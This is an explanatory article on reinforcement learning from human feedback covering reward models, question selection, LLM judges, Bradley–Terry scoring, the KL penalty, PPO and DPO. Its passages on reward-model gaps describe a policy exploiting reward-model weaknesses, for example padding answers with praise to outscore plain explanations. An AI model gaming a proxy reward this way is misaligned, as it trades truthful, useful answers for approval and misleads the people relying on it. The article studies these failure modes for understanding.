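# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how models learn by asking people, and how this goes wrong

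## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on goals that people can judge but cannot easily define. People compare samples of the system's output and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training adjusts the system to produce output that the second model scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and game-playing programs, but it is best known for being used to train chat assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models.

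RLHF builds on reinforcement learning, an older branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. Usually a programmer supplies the rule that computes the reward, which in a video game might be the score. RLHF replaces that rule with a model trained to predict human judgement.

RLHF is now only one part of the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes two other parts. One is imitation of example answers, which usually comes first. The other is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, where Lambert sees most of the current innovation. A fault in a finished assistant can come from any of these stages, so attributing it to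 RLHF requires evidence.

### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

Some tasks have a clear measure of success, such as whether a chess program wins. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues considered tasks where success is harder to measure, such as training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to tell from camera pixels and joint angles whether an egg is well scrambled. A programmer can write a rough substitute, but training will then often produce behaviour that scores well on the substitute without doing what the programmer wanted. The same researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that OpenAI, in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), described as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

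Much of what people ask of a language model can't be scored by a program. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of the customer prompts collected at OpenAI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). No program computes whether an explanation of why the sky is blue is true, clear and suited to the reader's age. A developer could reward short answers that contain the word "scattering", but the model would then learn to give such answers whether or not they explained the sky well. Most adults, however, can read two explanations and say which they prefer.

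Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assumed that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that checking a yes-or-no answer can take as much work as finding it, but that checking is easier again if the answer must come with an explanation. When the assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves, because they judge only the result and the training algorithm works out which steps led to it. Otherwise, the system has little reliable feedback to learn from.

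The idea is older than language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces it to revealed preference theory in economics, which formalises the idea that an observer can learn what people want from what they do. In machine learning, an early system called TAMER learned a reward from scores that people gave to an agent's actions, and several groups in the early 2010s collected rankings or comparisons in small simulated tasks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind extended the use of comparisons to Atari games and more complex simulated robots. By 2019 researchers were applying the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising and later for following instructions in general. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions,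 in January 2022. When it announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. The right answer, roughly, is that air scatters the blue in sunlight much more than the red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky.

The process starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its training data held plenty of explanations of the sky, but nothing in its training marks the sentence as a request. On the web the sentence might appear in a list of homework questions, so a likely continuation is "Explain why grass is green." Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might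 get theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model is predicting how a random web page would continue. Lambert gives an example from a much stronger base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with a state governor, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had the full course of later training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

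Developers next show the model example answers. People write good responses to a range of requests (today other models often generate them), and the model trains to imitate these word by word. After this it answers the question about the sky instead of extending the list. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out two limits of imitation. Good examples are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct wording. People often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one.

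The model produces two responses to the same request, which differ because it draws each word partly at random. One explains scattering in plain terms. The other is warmer and livelier, but it attributes the sky's colour to reflection from the oceans, which is a common mistake. A rater, a person who judges model outputs for training, reads both and records a comparison by marking the one about scattering as better.

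A comparison records which response the rater preferred, but not why. Liu and colleagues give a real example about the president of South Africa. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. It may have won because it was right, but it was also more courteous, more cautious and much longer, and we can't determine from this one comparison which of these explains the choice.

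The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of comparisons. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it until the responses that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. It can then score responses that no rater has seen.

In the last step, the language model acts as what reinforcement learning calls the policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy generates an answer about the sky and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less, without anyone having to write the answer that the policy ends up giving. If the ocean story used to turn up in one attempt out of ten, it might now turn up in one out of a thousand. Lambert stresses that imitation trains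 the model towards particular words in a particular text, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid.

In this last step, a learned reward replaces the raters, because Christiano and colleagues considered human feedback on every attempt prohibitively expensive. In their experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Developers often repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved policy's output.

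### What the training rewards

The rater's judgement is the only check in this process on whether the explanation of the sky is true. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score, which is a prediction of rater approval. That approval matches what is true or useful only as far as raters can tell the difference and care enough to act on it.

The score is therefore a proxy reward. Training raises it, but it is not the same as the quality that people wanted. Lambert calls the score "at best a proxy objective". Any way of answering that wins comparisons becomes more common, regardless of why it wins and whether or not the model intends to please anyone.

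Approval can still be a good guide. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). This comparison covers the whole training process, including the example answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' choices. But it is evidence against the idea that training on approval must make a model less truthful overall.

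The approval also comes from particular people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money, the researchers had only one rater judge most comparisons. The researchers also shaped the choices by writing the instructions and settling edge cases. They described the outcome as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group rather than with "human values" at large. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred the model's output at about the same rate, so the original group's preferences were not simply idiosyncratic. OpenAI nonetheless cautioned in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this gave no guarantee for any broader group.

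### Three gaps

RLHF can produce bad answers for more than one reason, and these need different fixes. Casper and colleagues divide the known problems into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy.

What people choose can differ from what they want. People who ask why the sky is blue want the true explanation, but a rater who half remembers hearing that it reflects the ocean may pick that answer, and so may a rater in a hurry. Casper and colleagues list limits on time, attention and care among the causes, and they note that paying raters per example gives them a motive to cut corners. Even with unlimited time, people in an experiment they cite missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Instructions can also widen the gap. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness while collecting training data, then reversed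 that priority for the final evaluation. Casper and colleagues consider careless mistakes tractable, but they class the fact that people can be misled as a fundamental problem, meaning one that only a method that was no longer RLHF could fully overcome.

The reward model can also mispredict what people choose, even if raters never make mistakes, because it has to generalize from a sample of their choices to new responses. If the better explanations in that sample were also longer, a reward model that tracks length will fit the data nearly as well as one that tracks accuracy, and it will then underrate a short, correct answer about the sky. Disagreement between raters also causes mispredictions, because no single score can match people who choose differently. More comparisons, and more varied ones, should make the reward model's predictions more accurate. They won't correct errors that raters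 make consistently, because a reward model that predicts those raters' choices accurately will reproduce their errors.

There is also a gap between a high predicted score and a good response, and it grows because training searches for high scores. A reward model may be right about nearly all the responses that raters saw and badly wrong about a few strange ones. Those few hardly matter until training begins, but training makes responses more probable when their scores are too high. The answer about the sky might come to open with praise for the question and restate its main point four times, a form that no rater ever judged, and outscore every plain explanation. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may drift too far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Developers commonly add a penalty on that drift. More careful raters would not close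 this gap by themselves, because they never saw these responses, unless developers go back and collect new comparisons.

### Two kinds of question

Asking raters for feedback is easy to confuse with asking users what they want. During training, raters judge which output is better, and their answers help train a model that many people will use. After training, the model may ask its user, for instance, whether an explanation of the sky is for a small child or a physics class. The user's answer ordinarily affects only that conversation.

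In the 2017 work, as OpenAI described it, the algorithm selected pairs for human feedback when it was most uncertain which was better. RLHF affects whether a finished assistant asks users questions through how raters judged responses that did. Suppose one response explains scattering to a general reader and the other asks who the explanation is for. The rater has to choose between them, usually without having written the request and, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, without seeing the context in which the response will appear. Their instructions for the final evaluation did count asking for clarification as helpful when a request was too confusing. About 8% of the reward model's training prompts were labeled ambiguous.

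The usual set-up is still poorly suited to clarifying questions. In the standard form that Lambert describes, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the reward applies only to that response. The benefit of a clarifying question comes in the next turn, after the user replies. Developers can train on longer conversations, but in the single-turn form the rater has to credit the question for a better answer that does not exist yet.

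## Choosing what to ask people

Human judgement is the expensive part of RLHF, so developers have to decide how to phrase and structure their questions and which outputs to ask raters about. Christiano and colleagues tested both choices in 2017, and researchers working on language models have since refined or disputed their conclusions.

### Comparisons instead of scores

People don't share a scale for scoring outputs out of ten. One rater's seven for an explanation of the sky may be another's five, and the same rater may mark more harshly after reading a very good answer. Asking raters to compare outputs instead removes the need for a shared scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially when judging simulated robots.

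A comparison also doesn't record how much better the winning clip was. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained some reward models on comparisons and others on each clip's total reward, with a program supplying both. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Because the program's totals were exact, human inconsistency alone can't explain the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks.

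### What the 2017 experiments found

Raters watched two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also click "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers recorded a tie as an even split between the clips and discarded pairs that raters couldn't judge. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

Clip length was a compromise. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, the time they took grew roughly in line with the length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this second range. They also tried single frames on the robot tasks and concluded that these would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

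The first experiments used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot travel to the right. Each task had a known reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used to measure how well it did. With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's.

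With 1,400 of the program's answers, the system did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, which makes a task easier to learn. On a four-legged robot, the system did clearly better with human answers than with the program's, apparently because the researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. But each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks.

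Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With the program's answers, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human answers usually worked as well as the program's or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, an untrained system moves at random and rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the system trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. On Q\*bert, the system trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

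These comparisons were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours and would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. Comparing two long answers about medicine takes more time and expertise, so developers of language models have more reason to choose their questions carefully.

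### Asking throughout training

The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. In one, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

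This happened because the agent's behaviour changed during training while the data did not. Clips of a beginner at Pong probably show many missed balls and few winning shots, so a reward model trained on them learns more about missing than about winning. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues first collected comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, then kept collecting comparisons of new behaviour at a gradually slower rate.

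Recent evidence from language models supports this. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy as new comparisons arrived. Using Google's Gemma models and fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. They also chose questions by uncertainty and added a small positive nudge to every reward signal, so it's unclear how much of the tenfold reduction in labels came from timing alone. They expect a thousandfold reduction with a million labels, but this is an extrapolation.

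### Asking where predictions disagree

Asking throughout training still leaves the choice of pairs. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among several reward models, as follows:

1. Train several reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons so far.
2. Gather about ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as people will see.
3. For each pair, have every reward model predict the probability that a person would prefer the first clip.
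4. Calculate the variance of these predictions, and show people the pairs with the highest variance.

Suppose the three predictions for one pair are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and their variance, the average squared distance from 0.5, is about 0.107. For another pair, all three predictions are 0.5, so the variance is zero. The rule selects the first pair, not the second, to show to a person.

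The two pairs have the same average prediction for different reasons. At most one of the three predictions for the first pair can be right, and a person's answer helps to show which. For the second pair, all three reward models predict that raters will split evenly, as they might between two equally good explanations of the sky, one formal and one chatty. Another person's answer would then be close to random. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction for language models in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, where they explain that more data can reduce a reward model's lack of knowledge but can't remove real differences in what people prefer.

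When Christiano and colleagues compared the rule with choosing pairs at random, it did not reliably help, and on some tasks it made performance worse. They called it a crude approximation. Three reward models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and they may disagree most about strange clips that are irrelevant to the task.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the ideal as choosing questions by their expected value of information, which is how much asking should improve the outcome on average. A developer would estimate how much each possible answer would improve the policy, weight each improvement by the answer's probability, and add the results. Suppose a policy always explains the sky in one style, and there is a 30% chance that people prefer another style by 10 points on a quality scale. If one question would settle the matter, it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3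 points. People might be equally likely to prefer either of two garbled explanations that the policy never produces, but asking them to compare the two is worth nothing because neither answer would change the policy's behaviour.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, because it would mean retraining the model for every possible answer to every candidate question. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes something close, which is to ask about the uncertain differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. The paper proves a limit on how much reward this method loses while learning, but only for a simplified problem of repeated choices among fixed options, which is very different from generating open-ended text.

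### Close calls or clear winners

For language models, a question usually consists of two responses to the same prompt. Researchers disagree about whether to choose pairs where the better response is obvious or pairs where it is hard to tell.

In statistical theory, comparisons are more informative when either response could plausibly win. Liu and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula linking scores to choices, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This product is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, 0.09 when one has a 90% chance and about 0.01 when one has a 99% chance. The information also grows with the difference between the responses in the features that the reward model uses, so comparing two near-copies provides little information.

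Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also favour near-ties, and they explain why the size of the uncertainty can mislead. If a reward model estimates that one response beats another by between 1 and 5 points, the range is wide but the winner is clear. An estimate of −0.5 to 0.7 for another pair is much narrower, yet leaves the winner unknown. Their rule selects the pair whose range would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero.

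Zhao and Jun construct a case with d unrelated pairs, one of them nearly tied, with a margin of ε. The goal is to predict the winner of every pair. A rule that looks only at the width of the range needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms. They chose the example to favour their rule, and they leave open how much a reward model that predicts these winners better would improve the language model trained with it.

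Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that pairs of responses with a clear winner worked better for training the language model itself. They collected responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 models and used a set of small reward models to estimate each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule then picked two responses for an LLM judge, a language model that graded them in place of a person.

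To test each set of labels, Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. They also trained a new reward model on the same labels. The table gives the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise.

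| Selection rule | Language model, mean gain on four benchmarks | Reward model, gain on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, with random sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that the uncertainty allows | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Small model against large model, no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for the language model and made no clear difference for the reward model. The two rules that selected pairs with large gaps worked well for both. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way, the language model outperformed versions trained on 60,000 random pairs or on the original dataset. This result is the basis for the claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about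 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset. The method reduced only the labeling, since the researchers still had to generate a large pool of responses.

The rule in the last row uses no labels. It always pairs a small model's response with a much larger model's and assumes the larger model's is better. It still gave the language model its highest average gain, although the advantage came mostly from one benchmark and disappeared under two other training methods. This complicates the case for asking anyone. Much of the language model's benefit seems to have come from training on pairs in which one response was clearly better, whether or not a judge had confirmed which one. Near-ties may still be better questions for finding out what people prefer. Zhao and Jun aim to predict preferences accurately, and the questions that serve that purpose may not be the best material for training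 a policy.

Choosing questions may also matter less when all the responses come from the model in training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit over random selection when DPO uses pairs of new responses from the current model. The experiments covered only one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't rule out gains from other strategies or at larger scales. The results may differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues because their pool of 30 models offered much larger differences in quality to choose from.

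A smaller test was more favourable to active selection. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used 1,400 comparisons and raised a reward model's accuracy from 56.1% with random pairs to 59.7% with their best setting. With 3,500 comparisons, the gap was wider, at 54.9% against 63.5%, but those figures came from a single run in which the random baseline did worse than it had with less data. The language model had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and another reward model replaced the human raters. The results are therefore weak evidence that active selection would help in a full-scale system.

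### Who answers

The answers also depend on who gives them and what the developer has told them to look for. The contractors who judged robots in 2017 had a ranked list of criteria for some tasks. For the one-legged robot, they looked first at movement to the right and used height to break ties. Contractors judging Atari clips first had to play the game for five minutes. Even with simple goals like these, instructions affected the result, as they did for the robot that learned from "standing upright". Instructions for judging language are harder to write, because raters may have to weigh truth against helpfulness or tone without an agreed rule for how much each counts.

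Raters also disagree after reading the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement between raters for InstructGPT, but a developer can't tell from that rate alone whether asking more people would help. If every pair had a better response and each rater independently spotted it 84% of the time, two raters would agree on about 73% of pairs, and the developer could recover the better response by asking more people and taking the majority view. Two raters would also agree on 73% of pairs if everyone gave the same answer on 46% of them and split evenly on the rest. More than half the pairs would then have no majority view, however many people the developer asked.

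Some methods therefore choose the rater as well as the question. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability number. A rater with a high number nearly always picks the response with the higher underlying reward, while a rater with a zero picks at random. The developer can then send difficult pairs to the raters whose answers should be most informative. Because a rater may be reliable about physics but not about law, newer versions let reliability vary with the subject.

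The approach has a deeper problem when raters want different things. A model that assumes one underlying reward may treat a careful person with unusual preferences as unreliable, and selecting for reliability would then remove those preferences from the data. Liu and colleagues argue that developers first have to decide what they are trying to estimate, such as the average preference, the preferences of a group or those of each individual. Developers cannot settle this by collecting more data.

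### Judges with written principles

Language models can replace some of these raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a list of written principles and had it choose which of two responses fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness, but people still compared responses for helpfulness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also uses a language model as a judge. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average wins.

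An LLM judge makes labelling cheaper and can apply the same written criteria to every pair. If developers change the criteria, they can relabel old data without recruiting anyone. A judge that reasons before answering may also avoid some mistakes that reward models make. Xu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed so that the wrong response often has the more appealing style. Their reward model, trained on fewer than 7,000 comparisons, picked the right response 68.0% of the time and did worse than chance on the hardest part. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model acting as judge, scored 88.1% overall and 78.9% on the hardest part.

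The judge took about eleven times as long as the reward model, so Xu and colleagues sent it only the pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain. Sending 44% of pairs this way raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number chosen at random. The benefit to the finished language model was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, its win rate rose from 28.1% with no judge to 29.8% when the judge handled about 18% of pairs. Another language model graded that benchmark, so a bias it shared with the judge could have contributed to the gain.

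Written principles make a developer's choices easier to inspect, but people still make those choices when they write the principles. A judge model's interpretation of a word like "helpful" also depends on its training, which may have included human feedback. Asking the model to score truthfulness doesn't give it facts it lacks. Individual raters' mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a single judge model that favors long answers may bias the entire dataset. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify the biases of prompts, raters or judges, and they don't present the judge as a full replacement for human preferences.

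### Mistakes that look settled

All these ways of using uncertainty can miss mistakes that most raters share. Suppose nine raters in ten prefer the mistaken explanation that the sky is blue because it reflects the oceans. After enough comparisons, all three reward models predict a 0.9 probability that a rater will prefer that explanation. The variance between their predictions is zero, so the 2017 rule gives no priority to asking about the pair again. Zhao and Jun's rule would treat the winner as known. Xu and colleagues' system would keep the reward model's verdict and not send the pair to the judge.

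Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for careless clicks, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. A rule that selects for large gaps might pick the ocean explanation again, but the same raters would give the same answer and strengthen the error. A developer would have to find the error by checking some of the pairs that the reward model predicts with high confidence against a physics reference instead of another rater's opinion.

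## Turning people's answers into a reward and the reward into behaviour

The developer starts with a long list of response pairs, in each of which a rater has marked the better response. The developer then finds scores that would explain those choices and decides how far to move the language model towards high-scoring responses. Both steps have a standard mathematical form, which shows how raters' choices affect the model.

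### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a score r and predicts how often raters will prefer response 1 to response 2:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

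Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose a rater chose the explanation of the sky that mentions scattering. If the reward model already scores that explanation 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that explanation 1 point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. When 73 raters out of 100 choose the scattering explanation, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, where the formula gives that choice a probability of 73%.

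For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Each response appeared in several pairs, so the model was trained on the same text several times in that pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting and took less computation.

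Only differences between scores for the same prompt have meaning. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a question about the sky doesn't change the predictions of which response people will choose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions predict the same choices, and lead to the same trained policy, if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. So a score of 4 for an explanation of the sky and 2 for a poem doesn't mean the explanation is better. Developers choose the zero point by convention; Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the example answers written by their raters averaged zero.

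The size of the gap between two scores also depends on an assumption. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, point out that if we know only which of two responses is better, any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order fits equally well. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three responses the same way as 1, 2 and 100. Bradley–Terry settles the spacing by assuming that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer the higher-scoring response. Gui and colleagues add that it's not obvious when this assumption holds.

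### What one number leaves out

The formula calculates the gap from how often a response wins, so it can't distinguish a widely shared preference from a strong one. If nine raters in ten find one explanation slightly clearer, the best-fitting gap is log 9, or about 2.2. The gap is the same if those nine raters think the other explanation is dangerously wrong.

The standard loss also leaves out the raters' reasons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) suggested that future work could ask raters to explain their choices or to edit a response until it was better, but the standard loss takes neither explanations nor edits as input.

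When raters disagree, the gap between the answers' scores shrinks, whether the raters waver or hold firmly opposed views. Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's choices. Suppose a third of raters rank three explanations as plain, detailed, playful. Another third rank them detailed, playful, plain, and the rest rank them playful, plain, detailed. Plain then beats detailed, detailed beats playful, and playful beats plain, each two times out of three. Scores can't reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three explanations the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

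It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in those four groups and 69.6% of choices in the group left out. The learned preferences therefore carried over well within this small and fairly uniform set of contractors, but a more varied population could disagree in more systematic ways. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that directly optimise the probability of winning a comparison, partly because giving each response a single score may be too restrictive.

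### The reward and the penalty

With a reward model in place, the developer could simply train the policy to get the highest possible score. The usual objective also charges for moving away from the starting point:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it was after learning to imitate example answers. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y) / π_ref(y) over the responses y that π produces. The number β sets how strongly the formula penalizes that movement.

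Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its output similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model has only two possible answers about the sky, and the better one starts at 20% and has a reward 1 point higher than the other. At β = 1, the factor is exp(1) = 2.72, so the better answer's weight becomes 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, compared with 0.8 for the other. Its probability rises to 0.54 / 1.34, or about 40%. At β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2) = 7.39, and the probability rises to about 65%.

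The table shows why those are the best places to stop. It sets the worse answer's reward at 0 and the better answer's at 1.

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (starting point) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.11 | **0.30** | 0.35 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.17 | **0.41** |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.20 |

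The solution depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every difference in reward has the same effect as halving β. We therefore need to know the scale of the rewards to judge how strongly a value such as β = 0.1 kept the model close to the original.

The exponential also makes the solution sensitive to large errors in the reward. If the reference model would produce a strange response once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else, the formula at β = 0.5 gives that response a probability of more than 99%. Optimizing a policy strongly against an imperfect reward model can therefore make its output worse, even though the policy correctly solves the stated problem.

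### Reaching the solution by small steps

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a language model, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over every possible response. The early systems approached it by trial and error with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, it works roughly as follows:

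1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the program subtracts β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the response's share of the penalty.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates the result that the policy would get on average. The difference between the actual result and this estimate is called the advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of words that led to a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those that led to a negative one. Then the cycle starts again with new responses.

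In the example with two answers, the better one initially gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, while the average is 0.2. The better answer has a positive advantage, so its probability rises, and its penalty rises with it. At β = 1 and a probability of 40%, both answers get about 0.30 after the penalty, so neither has an advantage and the policy stops changing.

PPO also limits each step by "clipping" the objective. Learning repeatedly from the same batch saves data, but Schulman and colleagues found that it often changed the policy so much that it did damage. With a limit of one-fifth, if a word had a probability of 20% when the policy generated it, raising that probability above 24% does not improve the objective any further in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without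 any limit, although one task made the average negative.

Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still carry it far from the reference model. The separate KL penalty in the RLHF objective measures the policy's total distance from that model.

PPO takes a lot of compute because it uses a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function, and has to generate new text throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a small model by current standards.

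### Reaching it without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the exact solution and runs it backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward can be recovered from the policy:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant contains the impossible sum over all responses. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward model's scores:

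loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Training on this loss adjusts the policy itself, and the target is the same, as the example shows. At β = 1, the better answer rises from 20% to 40.5% and the other falls from 80% to 59.5%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.70 and −0.30, and their difference is 1, the original gap in reward. These probabilities therefore give exactly the raters' 73% split.

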